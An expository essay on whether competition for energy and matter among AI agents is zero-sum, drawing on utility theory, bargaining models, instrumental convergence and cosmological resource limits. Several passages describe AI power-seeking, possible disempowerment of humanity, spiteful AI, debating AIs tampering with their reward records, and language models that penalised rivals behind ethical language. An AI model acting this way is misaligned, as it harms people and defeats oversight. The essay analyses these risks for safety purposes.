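# When competition for energy and resources among AI and other agents is zero-sum

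## Agents, utility functions and the default argument for competition

Economists and AI researchers use "agent" to mean anything that chooses its actions by how well it expects them to serve some goal. People are agents, and firms, states and a growing number of AI systems come close. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes the usual design of such AI systems, in which a user states an objective in ordinary language, a language model develops a plan, and the software around the model carries out the plan and revises it as results come in.

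All of these agents use energy and matter. Because a battery or a plot of land can serve only so many purposes, many writers on AI safety expect powerful AI systems to end up competing for resources, with each other and with people. How dangerous that would be depends a good deal on whether the competition is zero-sum, meaning that one side can gain only what the other loses. In a zero-sum competition, the parties have nothing to negotiate about, since any agreement that helps one of them harms the other. Otherwise, there may be some arrangement that all of them prefer to a fight, and the problem is to find it and ensure that they keep to it. To tell the two situations apart, we need a precise account of what an agent wants, and the standard one is the utility function.

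### Utility and gambles

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome. An agent seldom knows for certain what an act will lead to, so it compares acts by their expected utility. To calculate this, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome given the act, then adds up the products. It prefers the act with the highest expected utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry but carrying the umbrella has utility 5, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 for certain, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. If the three utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes are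 ranked in the same order, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker leaves it at home.

The two versions differ in the spacing between the utilities. In the first, the burdened walk sits halfway between the worst outcome and the best, so the agent prefers it to any gamble between those two that offers less than an even chance of the best. In the second, it sits only a third of the way up, so the agent prefers a gamble with a 40% chance of the best. Adding 100 to every number, or tripling every number, would not change the agent's choices. Formally, U and xU + y describe the same preferences for any positive x and any y. A utility of 7 therefore means nothing by itself, and neither does the fact that one agent's number is larger than another's, because Alice's 10 and Bob's 10 are points on two scales that share neither a zero nor a unit.

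Utility here describes how an agent ranks outcomes, not how much pleasure it feels, and the ranking need not be selfish. For example, an agent's utility could rise with the number of trees in Norway. Saying that an AI system "wants" something means only that its choices follow such a ranking, not that it has feelings. Utility also differs from the resources an agent holds. An extra kilowatt-hour can matter a great deal to an agent with an empty battery and hardly at all to one with a full battery.

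John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that any agent whose preferences over gambles satisfy four consistency axioms chooses as if it maximised the expected value of a utility function. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, whose papers started much of the debate about the goals of advanced AI, gave a reason to expect AI systems to have consistent preferences. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he pointed out that an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis would drive round in circles, using up fuel without ever improving its position by its own standards, and that other agents could exploit it. He expected that a system able to modify itself would remove such inconsistencies.

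In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) was more guarded, observing that an agent loses little by keeping some incoherent beliefs if it does not expect to meet a clever exploiter. Tarsney also doubts that the threat of exploitation forces every capable agent to maximise expected utility, but he keeps expected utility as an assumption about how an agent pursues its goals, whatever those goals are. Used this way, the model suits the subject well enough, because nobody yet knows what goals future AI systems will have.

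### Three kinds of game

A game, in the technical sense, is a situation in which what each agent gets depends on what the others do as well. In the tables that follow, A picks a row and B picks a column, and each cell gives A's utility and then B's. In matching pennies, A wins if the two coins show the same face and B wins if they differ:

| | B: heads | B: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A: heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
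| **A: tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The two numbers add up to 1 in every cell. In *Examples of Games*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham define a constant-sum game by this property. They then set the constant to zero for convenience, which they can do because a utility scale can be shifted. This gives the more familiar name, zero-sum.

The online essay *Zero sum is a misnomer* emphasizes that doubling B's utilities does not change B's preferences, so adding them to A's has no meaning without some further assumption. In matching pennies, where a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, doubling B's utilities makes the total 1 in some outcomes and 2 in others, though neither player has any reason to play differently. A game must therefore be defined as zero-sum if *some* permissible rescaling of the two utility functions makes the total the same in every outcome. This means that the players' preferences are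 completely opposed, so that whenever A prefers one gamble over the outcomes to another, B has the reverse preference.

At the opposite pole lies the common-payoff game, in which all players have the same utility in every outcome. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road play one:

| | B: keep left | B: keep right |
|---|---|---|
| **A: keep left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A: keep right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

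Two drivers can crash even when neither has anything to gain at the other's expense. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) produced this kind of failure with language models in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They trained one model on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Hammond and colleagues also warn against confusing symmetric preferences with common payoffs. Two agents who both want a prize that only one of them can win have symmetric preferences, but their game is not a common-payoff one because they don't rank the outcomes identically, as members of a team do when the team wins or loses as a whole.

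Most situations lie between the poles. Suppose that A and B both draw on a generator that yields 10 units of energy a day, and that each can either share it or try to seize it. If both share, each gets 5. If only one tries to seize it, that agent gets 8 and leaves the other 1, the last unit having gone on the takeover. If both try, the struggle eats up most of the output and each is left with 2. Let each agent's utility simply equal the units it receives:

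| | B: share | B: seize |
|---|---|---|
| **A: share** | 5, 5 | 1, 8 |
| **A: seize** | 8, 1 | 2, 2 |

The agents' interests clash here, since A's favourite outcome is B's least favourite and vice versa. But both prefer sharing (5, 5) to fighting (2, 2), and rescaling can't make the game zero-sum because rescaling never reverses a preference.

An outcome is better for everyone than an alternative when it gives each agent a higher utility. Checking this only requires comparing each agent's utilities with its own, so the agents need no common scale. An outcome lies on the Pareto frontier when no available change would help one agent without hurting another. Every outcome of a zero-sum game lies on the frontier, so the players have nothing to negotiate. In the generator game, the fight lies well inside the frontier.

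The agents may still fight. With these payoffs, A gets more by seizing whether B shares (8 rather than 5) or seizes (2 rather than 1), and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Hammond and colleagues use the word "conflict" for any outcome of a mixed game that falls short of the frontier, from war to overfishing. They judge, without counting cases, that the vast majority of real strategic interactions are mixed. This is plausible, since even enemies at war usually share an interest in not destroying the land they are fighting over.

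### What counts as a resource

Omohundro's list of basic resources is space, time, free energy and matter, and Bostrom's is nearly the same. In physics, free energy is energy that can do work. The air in a warm room contains heat, but a computer at the same temperature as the room cannot run on it. Computing power and land, which come up in most discussions of AI, are combinations of these basic resources. Computing power is matter, in the form of chips, plus usable energy, and land is space plus the sunlight and minerals that come with it.

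*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) defines a resource much more loosely, as anything that makes further actions available to an agent, including technology. This broad definition suits the paper's mathematics, but it hides a difference that matters for competition. One agent can share the design of a better solar cell with another and still use it, but two agents cannot both use the same joule of energy. AI theorists expect agents to compete over things that cannot be shared in this way, and "resource" refers only to those things from here on.

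Almost any goal takes energy and resources to pursue. Bostrom's example of a harmless-looking goal is calculating the decimals of pi without end. Every digit takes computation, which requires hardware and power, so an agent with more of both can calculate more digits. It could also put extra resources into backup copies and defences, which make the calculation less likely to be cut short. Omohundro's example is a robot whose goal is to win chess games. It would benefit from faster processors and from money for chess books and tutors.

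### The default argument

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that AI systems with harmless goals can behave harmfully, because certain "drives" will appear in any sufficiently advanced system. By a drive he meant a tendency that will be there unless someone explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims, he argued, raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Staying in existence is one such aim, and acquiring resources is another. Applied to resources and extended to several agents, the argument runs as follows:

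1. Capable agents choose the actions that best serve their goals.
2. For most goals, an agent can do better with more resources than with fewer, however many it already has.
3. So most capable agents will try to get more, unless something in their goals tells against it.
4. Resources are limited, and what one agent uses another cannot.
5. So capable agents with different goals will compete for them.

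Omohundro (2016) argues in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that if your goal is to play good chess, and if more resources help you play better chess, then you should try to get more resources. The conclusion depends on the second condition, which is easy to take for granted, and whether that condition holds depends on the goal.

The argument that an agent would actually take resources relies on what its goal leaves out. A utility function that counts only chess victories subtracts nothing for robbing a bank, so a robot with that function would judge a robbery only by its effect on its chess. Benson-Tilsen and Soares similarly show in a formal model that an agent indifferent to a region still has reason to strip it of resources if doing so yields more than it uses.

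"Compete" in the conclusion can mean anything from bidding for a power contract to fighting a war over the power station. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro listed ways a system might obtain what others hold, including trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect their agents to trade for as long as trade yields more than taking the goods by force or other means. So even on the premises of the default argument, whether agents turn to violence depends on their relative strength and on what they would lose by fighting.

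Bostrom's claim that a very wide range of goals would lead to unlimited acquisition concerns a "singleton", a superintelligence without serious rivals. Where agents of similar power compete, he wrote, further acquisition may not be worthwhile, and strategic considerations complicate the picture in ways that nobody yet fully understands. The argument therefore applies most clearly where one AI system faces much weaker people, and much less clearly to struggles between AI systems of equal strength.

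More recent critics dispute the inference from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that certain things would help achieve many goals from the claim that many agents will pursue them. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Predicting catastrophe requires the still stronger claim that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Tarsney defends part of the original idea. In his analysis, power is useful for most possible goals, but without knowing an agent's goals we often cannot tell which of its options gives it more power, so the claim is less useful for predicting behavior than it seems. It is more useful for predicting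 the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

Thorstad's objection weakens the claim that agents will steal resources much more than the claim that they will bid against each other for them. Two scrupulous agents that each want the output of the same solar farm are competing for it, even if neither would steal it. The objection therefore leaves intact a milder argument that agents with different goals will often want the same energy, though how far they will go to get it is a separate question.

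Even the milder form rests on two premises that are open to question. One is that an agent always wants more resources. The chess robot may have a use for every extra processor, but an agent whose only task is to keep one greenhouse at 20 degrees might have no use for more than a modest heater and a spare.

The other is that one agent's gain is another's loss. This is true of energy, since B cannot spend a joule that A has already spent. But a game is zero-sum only if the agents' utilities are opposed. In the generator game, two agents each wanted as much energy as possible from a source of fixed output, and both did better by sharing it than by fighting over it.

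## Zero-sum in resources and zero-sum in what agents want

People who call a contest over energy "zero-sum" usually mean that the holdings add up to a fixed total. If a battery stores 100 units and A takes 60, at most 40 remain for B. In game theory, the term means that the agents' utilities are opposed, which a fixed total of energy does not guarantee. Readers discussing *Zero sum is a misnomer* suggested stating what the sum is a sum of. Theft is zero-sum in property if the thief damages nothing, and an election is zero-sum in seats, but neither has to be zero-sum in what the people involved care about.

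Being zero-sum in resources and being zero-sum in what agents want are easy to confuse because they coincide in the simplest case. Suppose that A and B must divide 100 units, with no waste or uncertainty, and that each always wants more. A prefers a 60–40 split in its favor to an even split, and B prefers the even split. They disagree in the same way about any other pair of divisions, however much or little each values an extra unit. The two ideas differ only once the agents can gamble or destroy resources, and a fight usually involves both risk and destruction.

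### Dividing 100 units when either side could fight

Suppose that A and B each win a fight with probability 1/2, that the winner takes all 100 units, and that fighting itself uses up no resources and does no damage. Each side will accept a share only if the share gives it at least as much utility as it expects from fighting. The bargaining range is the set of divisions that meet this condition for both sides.

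In the first case, both agents have linear utility, so every unit is worth the same to them. The fight is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to each. Both therefore insist on at least 50 units, so only an even split satisfies them, and it is no better for either than fighting. Their utilities add up to 100 in every outcome, so this game is zero-sum in utility as well as in resources.

Now let each agent's utility be the square root of the units it holds, so that 25 units have a utility of 5 and 100 units a utility of 10. Fighting gives each agent an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, the same as holding 25 units for certain. Each agent therefore accepts 25 units or more, so both accept any split that gives A between 25 and 75. At an even split, each has a utility of about 7.07, well above the 5 it expects from fighting.

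Finally, suppose that each agent's utility rises steadily until it has 30 units and then stops rising. A fight gives each agent an even chance of getting all it wants, which is worth as much as 15 units for certain, so the range runs from 15 to 85. Between 30 and 70, both agents have everything they want, so neither would be better off even if it won a fight.

Real fights also destroy things. If this one burns 20 units, the winner gets only 80, and the ranges become:

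| Utility of each agent | A's share in an acceptable deal, if fighting is free | If fighting burns 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50 only | 40 to 60 |
| Square root | 25 to 75 | 20 to 80 |
| Satisfied at 30 | 15 to 85 | 15 to 85 |

Even the linear agents now have something to negotiate about. The burned units make no difference to the agents satisfied at 30, because the winner still has 80, far more than it can use.

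The example is a variant of one in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon. In Fearon's version, two parties are dividing $100, and each has an even chance of winning it all in a war that costs each of them $20. War is then worth $30 to each, so both do better with any whole-dollar split that gives each of them between $31 and $69. Fearon also noted that risk-averse parties have a bargaining range even when war costs nothing, as the agents with square-root utility do here.

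Both sides can also gain from a deal when the odds are uneven. If A wins with probability 0.9 and the fight still destroys 20 units, linear agents accept any split that gives A between 72 and 92 units. The range is again 20 units wide, because for linear agents its width always equals the amount the fight would destroy. The weaker side gets only 8 to 28 units, so a positive-sum situation can still be very unequal.

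Two agents who like risk may find no split of the resources that both prefer to a destructive fight, but both would do better by tossing a coin for the undamaged stock. Suppose utility is the square of the units held, and a fight over 100 units gives each agent an even chance of winning the 80 that survive. The fight is worth 0.5 × 6,400 = 3,200 to each, so each would give it up only for about 57 units, and they can't both have 57. A coin toss for all 100 units is worth 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,000 to each. The same reasoning covers any two agents who want more and care only about their own holdings, because they could run whatever gamble the fight offers on the intact stock instead. Fearon mentions that Mafia families apparently avoided destructive wars by allotting construction contracts by lottery, a method that also helps when the prize is indivisible, such as a throne. Agents may still fail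 to reach or keep such a bargain, for instance because they bluff about their strength or cannot bind themselves to the terms.

How close a dispute is to zero-sum in utility also depends on the size of the stakes relative to what the agents already hold. Suppose the agents with square-root utility already hold 10,000 safe units each and are disputing another 100. If fighting is free, they now accept only splits that give each between about 49.94 and 50.06 units, because their utility is almost linear over so small a change. A commenter on *Zero sum is a misnomer* made the same point about money, noting that a gamble over £100 feels very different to someone with £100 than to someone with £10,000. A dispute between two AI systems over a small additional power contract may therefore be nearly zero-sum in utility as well as in energy, but the same systems would have a great deal to lose by gambling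 everything they have. This is one reason why Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends that AI companies consider making their systems risk-averse in resources.

Agents with a wide bargaining range still compete over where in it they settle. If two linear agents can agree on any split that gives A between 40 and 60, A wants 60 and B wants A to get 40. John Nash divided bargaining into a stage where the parties commit to threats and a stage where they make demands. If rational demands always lead to a deal on the Pareto frontier, the threats only determine which point on the frontier the parties reach, so the threat stage by itself is as adversarial as a zero-sum game. This may be why negotiation often feels zero-sum to the people in it, even when both sides would lose badly if talks broke down.

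### When two agents are completely opposed

The linear agents in the free fight were completely opposed, while the agents with square-root utility were opposed only over certain divisions. A theorem states exactly what complete opposition requires. Two agents rank all gambles in opposite orders only if one agent's utility is a positive rescaling of minus the other's:

U_B = −a × U_A + b, where a is positive.

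When this holds, multiplying A's utility by a and subtracting b makes the two utilities sum to zero in every outcome.

To see why, consider the outcomes A likes most and least, which B must rank the other way round. Suppose A is indifferent between a third outcome and a gamble with a 70% chance of A's best outcome and a 30% chance of its worst. B must be indifferent too, because if B preferred one of the two, A would have to prefer the other. The third outcome therefore lies 70% of the way up A's utility scale and 70% of the way down B's. The same argument works for every outcome, so a graph of B's utility against A's is a straight line sloping downwards.

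The agents with square-root utility fail this test at the even split. That split lies 71% of the way up both agents' scales, whereas complete opposition would require it to lie only 29% of the way up B's. Both agents also prefer the even split to a coin toss for the whole stock. On the graph, their outcomes form a curve that bulges outwards. Any gamble between two points on the curve falls inside it, so both agents could do better than by taking the gamble.

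The proof is harder in an actual game because players who choose independently can't produce every possible gamble. For example, two people tossing separate coins can't arrange to get two heads half the time and two tails the other half. The game theorist Robert Aumann asserted in 1987 that the result still holds, and textbooks repeated the claim without proof. In 2009, Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou proved it for games with finitely many options in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*.

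One of their two proofs runs roughly as follows. Rescale both players' payoffs to run from 0 to 1, and reverse B's, so that the theorem is equivalent to the two payoff tables being identical. Suppose they are not, and find the cell where they differ most. The players can mix their strategies so that A's expected payoff equals its payoff in that cell, while giving some probability to another cell in which the tables agree. A is then indifferent between the mixture and the cell, so B must be indifferent too. The average difference between the tables over the mixture would therefore be as large as the largest difference. But an average that includes a zero can't be as large as the maximum, so the tables must be identical.

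Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, extended the result to a much wider class of games, including some with infinitely many options. They also corrected a common reading of Aumann's remark, noting that a game can be adversarial over its sure outcomes but stop being so once the players may randomise, as happens to the agents with square-root utility.

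Two agents are therefore completely opposed only if they rank outcomes in opposite order and their preferences about every intermediate outcome match exactly in strength. Agents whose goals nobody designed to clash would meet this condition only by coincidence, unless each agent's utility is linear in its share of the same fixed stock and neither has anything else at stake.

The theorem applies to two players. With three, knowing that a game is zero-sum is much less informative, because any two-player game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player whose utility is minus the sum of the other two. The original two players can still gain as much from cooperating as before. If two AI systems divided a region between them at the expense of the people living there, the three-sided game might be zero-sum, but the two systems would still have good reason to make a deal.

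*Positive sum doesn’t mean “win-win”* (2026) points out that a larger total of money or energy can still leave some people worse off. If A gains $5 and B loses $2, the total rises by $3, but B still loses. A could compensate B if the gains are transferable and divisible, both sides know what they are, and A can commit to paying. A new power station that floods a village is positive-sum in energy whether or not anyone compensates the villagers. Here a situation counts as positive-sum only if some available outcome is better for every party than fighting or acting alone.

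### Would each rather both perish?

We can distinguish many rivalries from complete opposition by asking whether each agent would rather have both of them perish than let the other win everything. Suppose that A wants to calculate digits of pi and B wants to grow orchids. B prefers winning everything to perishing, so if the two were completely opposed, A would rather have both perish than let B win. But A gets no digits in either case, so it has no preference between them.

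If A wins, A gets a utility of 1 and B gets 0. If B wins, these are reversed, and if both are ruined, both get 0. These three points do not lie on one line, so no rescaling of the utilities can make the game zero-sum. A would rather have a 1% chance of winning, with B winning otherwise, than see both of them destroyed. In a zero-sum version the payoffs might be (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (0, 0), and each agent would then be indifferent between certain ruin and a coin toss for everything. Very few goals make an agent that averse to a rival's success.

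One objection is that shared ruin will hardly ever happen. A war on Earth might use very little energy compared with what the winner could later collect from the rest of the galaxy, and one side may eventually grow strong enough to take everything. If the only possible outcomes are total victory for A or for B, the game is automatically zero-sum, because the two points representing their payoffs must lie on a line.

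This objection has some force for agents whose utility is linear in resources. Their bargaining range is only as wide as the waste they avoid, so if a war would destroy a tenth of a unit out of 100, a peaceful division saves them only that tenth between them, though they may have other reasons to trade. Agents with square-root utility would still accept any share from about 25 to 75, because they mainly dislike the risk of ending up with nothing. Their conflict would be zero-sum only if they had no way to divide the stock lastingly or to agree on a lottery that left the loser with something. That is a strong assumption about technology and military power, and it doesn't follow from fixed resources alone.

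A prominent political theorist once told the economist Thomas Schelling how much Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict* had done for his thinking. According to Schelling's account, which *"Zero Sum," Framing Games, and Pareto* repeats, the theorist had not understood until then that a conflict could be inherently non-zero-sum. In *Positive sum-bias*, Schubert warns that people sometimes make the opposite mistake of taking a zero-sum situation for a positive-sum one, and that encouraging everyone to see more room for cooperation would make this error worse. Some wants are opposed, and making more energy available does not reconcile them.

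### Wants that refer to the rival

So far, each agent has cared about its own holdings, and B has mattered to A only as a competitor for the same units. But agents can also want things that directly involve a rival. Two AI systems that each want to be the most powerful system in the world cannot both succeed, however much energy there is. If being ahead has utility 1, being behind has utility 0 and a tie has utility 1/2, the two utilities add up to 1 whether the agents hold 100 units or a million.

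The same applies to an agent that cares only about its share of all available energy. If the stock doubles, the shares still add up to one. Destroying part of the stock doesn't harm such agents either, so the usual argument against fighting, that it wastes resources, fails. If their odds of winning are even, they are indifferent between fighting and splitting the energy evenly.

An agent may want relative power only as a means to something else. A state that is better armed than its neighbour is safer from attack, and a firm in a closed market may profit later if a competitor loses money today. These rivalries can fade if circumstances change, for instance if reliable defences make each agent's holdings safe. But an agent that wants to be ahead for its own sake would remain a rival even if everyone's holdings were safe.

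Spite goes further than a desire to be ahead, because a spiteful agent wants the other to do badly. Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham (2005), in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, model it as a weighted difference between an agent's own profit and its competitors' profit. *Non-Asymptotic Mean-Field Games* (2014) writes this with a weight α, which for two agents dividing energy becomes:

U_A = (1 − α) × A's units − α × B's units.

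At α = 0 the agent is merely selfish, and at α = 1 it cares only about hurting its rival.

Return to the fight that burns 20 units, and suppose that both agents have the same α. Fighting is then worth 40 × (1 − 2α) to each, while a deal that gives A x units is worth x − 100α to A. A therefore accepts a deal only if x is at least 40 + 20α, and B makes the corresponding demand. The range shrinks as spite grows:

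| α | A's share in an acceptable deal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 to 60 |
| 0.1 | 42 to 58 |
| 0.25 | 45 to 55 |
| 0.5 | 50 only |
| More than 0.5 | None |

At α = 0.5, each agent cares only about the difference between the two holdings. One agent's lead is the other's deficit, so the utilities sum to zero whether the stock grows, shrinks or disappears.

When α is above 0.5, a larger stock, split evenly, leaves both agents worse off. With α = 0.75, an even split of 100 units is worth −25 to each agent, while each gets 0 if neither has anything. Both would therefore agree to destroy the whole stock, and because they share this interest, the game is no longer strictly zero-sum.

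The table also shows that both agents can answer "yes" to the question about perishing even when the game isn't zero-sum. An agent with α = 0.1 values shared ruin at 0 and a rival's total victory at −10, so it would rather see both perish than see the rival win everything. Yet it would settle for anything from 42 to 58 units. A "no" from either agent is still enough to show that the game isn't zero-sum.

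How an agent ranks its own gain against its rival's loss also matters. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (2025) objects to the weighted formula, arguing that shareholders are seldom willing to lose money just to make a competitor lose more. It proposes agents that maximise their own gain first, and harm a rival only when they lose nothing by doing so. In the costly fight, two such agents would still accept any share strictly between 40 and 60. If A were offered exactly 40, it could expect the same from fighting, so it would fight to keep B from getting 60. This milder spite barely narrows the bargaining range, but it could still do damage wherever an agent can hurt a rival without losing anything itself.

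Spite can also obstruct ordinary trade. *On Trade in Bilateral Oligopolies with Altruistic and Spiteful Agents* (2018) describes small markets where trade would bring large material gains, but where an equilibrium with trade may not exist if some traders are spiteful. In one example, two sellers want to harm the buyers, but the more the sellers bring to market, the more the buyers end up with.

In an auction, by contrast, spite can raise the price without physically destroying anything, because a bidder who expects to lose may keep bidding to make the winner pay more. Brandt and colleagues found that when bidders are at all spiteful but still care about their own profit, a sealed-bid auction earns the seller more on average if the winner pays the second-highest bid than if the winner pays its own bid. If AI systems bid spitefully for computing power, the data-centre owner would profit.

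### Could AI systems acquire such wants?

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. They say spite makes conflict more likely because a spiteful agent minds less when a fight destroys resources on both sides, and gains more from winning because the loser is left with less. They suggest several ways training might produce spite. If developers train several agents together and keep whichever scores highest, an agent can improve its chances by lowering the others' scores as well as by raising its own. Training an AI to imitate vengeful people could also make it spiteful. Spite might also help an agent in bargaining, because others give way to an agent that seems willing to bear heavy losses.

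Macé and colleagues propose two remedies, selecting agents on absolute instead of relative performance and replacing zero-sum games in training with other tasks that teach the same skills. They are not confident that this would work. One difficulty is that developers may want an AI system to punish cheating, and punishment can look much like spite from the outside. They identify plausible pressures but don't measure how strong those pressures are in actual training.

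Even training on a strictly zero-sum game doesn't necessarily produce AI systems with opposed wants. Suppose two AI systems are trained by debating each other, and the winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser −1. They are opposed if each wants to win the debate, but if each wants a high number in its own reward record, they could both benefit by breaking into the computer that keeps the records and entering a 1 for each of them.

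Some experiments have tested whether language models care how their results compare with a rival's. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) asked eight models, since superseded, to choose among four options that each gave points to the model and to a rival model. They then told the model whether it was ahead or behind, and later what the rival had supposedly chosen, letting it revise its choice each time. The results varied widely. Llama 4 Maverick imposed large penalties on its rival even when this lowered its own score, and a Qwen model responded to an aggressive move by giving up four points to lower its rival's score, while Grok 3 mini mostly pursued its own points.

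In one version of the game, a model could take 5 points and give its rival 7, or take 4 and give its rival 2. The first option is better for both, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose the second in every round and defended it on ethical grounds, saying that both sides gained. Under the spite formula, only an agent with α above 1/6 would make that choice. Ramamoorthy and colleagues comment that ethical language can hide competitive positioning. Mistral Small reliably made the same choice and appealed to fairness, but they class it as consistently cooperative. That classification is hard to accept, because the rejected option would have given both models more.

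It is less clear that the models cared about relative standing for its own sake. The instructions described a scored evaluation alongside a rival, so a model could reasonably have concluded that its job was to come out ahead. Later work also suggests that such choices are a poor guide to behaviour in real games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences both from standard psychological and economic tests and from their play in strategic games. In the games, the models gave more weight to money than in the tests, and nearly all of that weight went to their own payoff, with altruism close to zero. Models that play this way are much closer to the selfish agents, who would take any share from 40 to 60 to avoid a fight that burns 20 units, than to the agents who would rather burn the stock.

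## Whether the stock of energy and matter is fixed

The agents in the previous examples had 100 units to divide, and they could destroy some of those units but not add more. In reality, the total can also grow. Two agents that share one power station can build a second, and both may end up with more energy than either could have won by seizing the first. So even when outcomes are measured in resources, a contest over energy is zero-sum only over a period in which nobody can add to the supply. That period may last an evening, a decade or the lifetime of the stars.

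### Flows, stocks and shared knowledge

Sunlight and grid power are flows. Today's sunlight is gone by nightfall whether or not anyone captures it, and no agent can use next year's in advance. Agents compete over the land and equipment that capture a flow, and they save nothing by leaving it unused. Coal, uranium and the hydrogen in stars are stocks, so when one agent burns a tonne, another can never use it. Agents could save a stock for later, but each has a reason to take its share early if it expects others to do so. Fisheries and forests lie in between, because they regrow if their users leave enough behind.

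When a region's power stations are at full capacity on a winter evening, a megawatt used by one data centre is unavailable to another. Over ten years, the data centres' owners can increase the supply by paying for new power stations. Human energy use is far below the physical limits. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, while Earth intercepts about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight, which is less than a billionth of the Sun's output.

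Better designs also raise the total, and an agent that shares one can still use it. Replacing solar panels that convert 20% of sunlight into electricity with ones that convert 30% gives 50% more power from the same roof. But A may keep such a design secret if it fears what B would do with the extra energy.

Conservation of energy does not imply that every agent's gain is another's loss, because agents need free energy, the kind that can do work, which is not conserved. Earth radiates about as much energy into space as it receives, but the energy arrives as sunlight from a very hot surface and leaves as infrared from a cool one, and nearly all life depends on this difference. Most of the Sun's light goes into empty space, so an agent can capture more of it without taking anything from others. A war can also waste a great deal of usable energy, even though the total amount of energy stays the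 same.

In a closed system, however, free energy can only fall. The total that all agents can ever use is therefore limited, and the limit depends on how much matter they can reach. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, estimated that a civilisation confined to a single supercluster of galaxies would have about 3 × 10⁴⁷ kilograms of matter. One that expanded at half the speed of light could reach about 6 × 10⁵⁰ kilograms, and one that expanded at 99% of light speed about 2 × 10⁵². About 85% of this is dark matter, which may be of little use. The expansion of space is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so the limit also falls while agents delay expanding, for instance because they are fighting each other.

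### Saving energy for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues also argued that the same joule will be worth far more in the distant future. They relied on Landauer's limit, a result in physics according to which erasing one bit of information uses at least

E = k × T × ln 2,

where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is a constant. A computer can in principle avoid erasing information during most of its work, but it must still correct errors, and that eventually requires erasure. The coldest surroundings on offer are the radiation that fills space. It is now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled to a floor of roughly 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees. A joule will then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it does today.

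A civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible should therefore gather its materials and then go dormant, or "aestivate", until the universe is much colder. On these figures, converting the mass of the Earth into energy then would power more computation than burning the whole observable universe now. The total would still be finite, because the temperature never reaches zero. If the argument is right, rivals that care about computation have a very strong shared interest in not using energy on a war today.

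Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) replied in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that the argument confuses energy with free energy. Erasure uses up order, or "negentropy", which is the gap between how disordered a system is and how disordered it could be. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature. Waiting helps only if the computer has to dump its disorder into the background radiation. But today's universe is full of things at different temperatures, and an engine running between a hot body and a cold one can power the erasure and leave the disorder in the cold body. So until a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such temperature difference, it has no reason to wait.

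The reply looks right about the physics of the present universe. Sandberg and colleagues had already noted that erasure could draw on an ordered store of something other than energy, though they expected that making one would usually take work. Bennett and colleagues warn that their model is crude, and that both the original argument and their rebuttal may fail if the radiation within reach is effectively limited.

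The dispute matters for conflict because, if the reply is right, a civilisation gains much less by waiting and has another reason to acquire matter. It could use even inert, lukewarm matter to build insulated containers, trap background radiation inside them, and put its disorder there instead of releasing it into open space. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of the universe is an additional incentive to control as much of it as possible, including the parts that would otherwise be worthless.

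### Waste through racing

Agents can also shrink the total by racing to claim it. In a simple contest model from economics, A and B each hold 50 units and another 100 lie unclaimed. Each spends some of its own units on the race and receives a share of the 100 in proportion to its spending. If both spend 25, neither can gain by spending more or less. Each ends up with 75 units, whereas each would have had 100 if they had agreed to split the prize evenly without racing. Ten agents racing under the same rule would spend a total of 90 units to claim the 100. Everyone would prefer the agreement, so the situation is positive-sum even though nobody can add to the initial stock.

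In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson applied similar reasoning to the settlement of space. He assumed that colonists differ in how they behave and that nobody can enforce property rights in empty star systems, so each system goes to whoever arrives first. Colonies that put more of their resources into fast probes get further ahead, and their descendants come to dominate the frontier. If a typical frontier colony founded more than one successor, some colonies could trade the surplus for extra speed without dying out. The frontier therefore keeps accelerating until, on average, only one of the probes a colony launches survives to found another.

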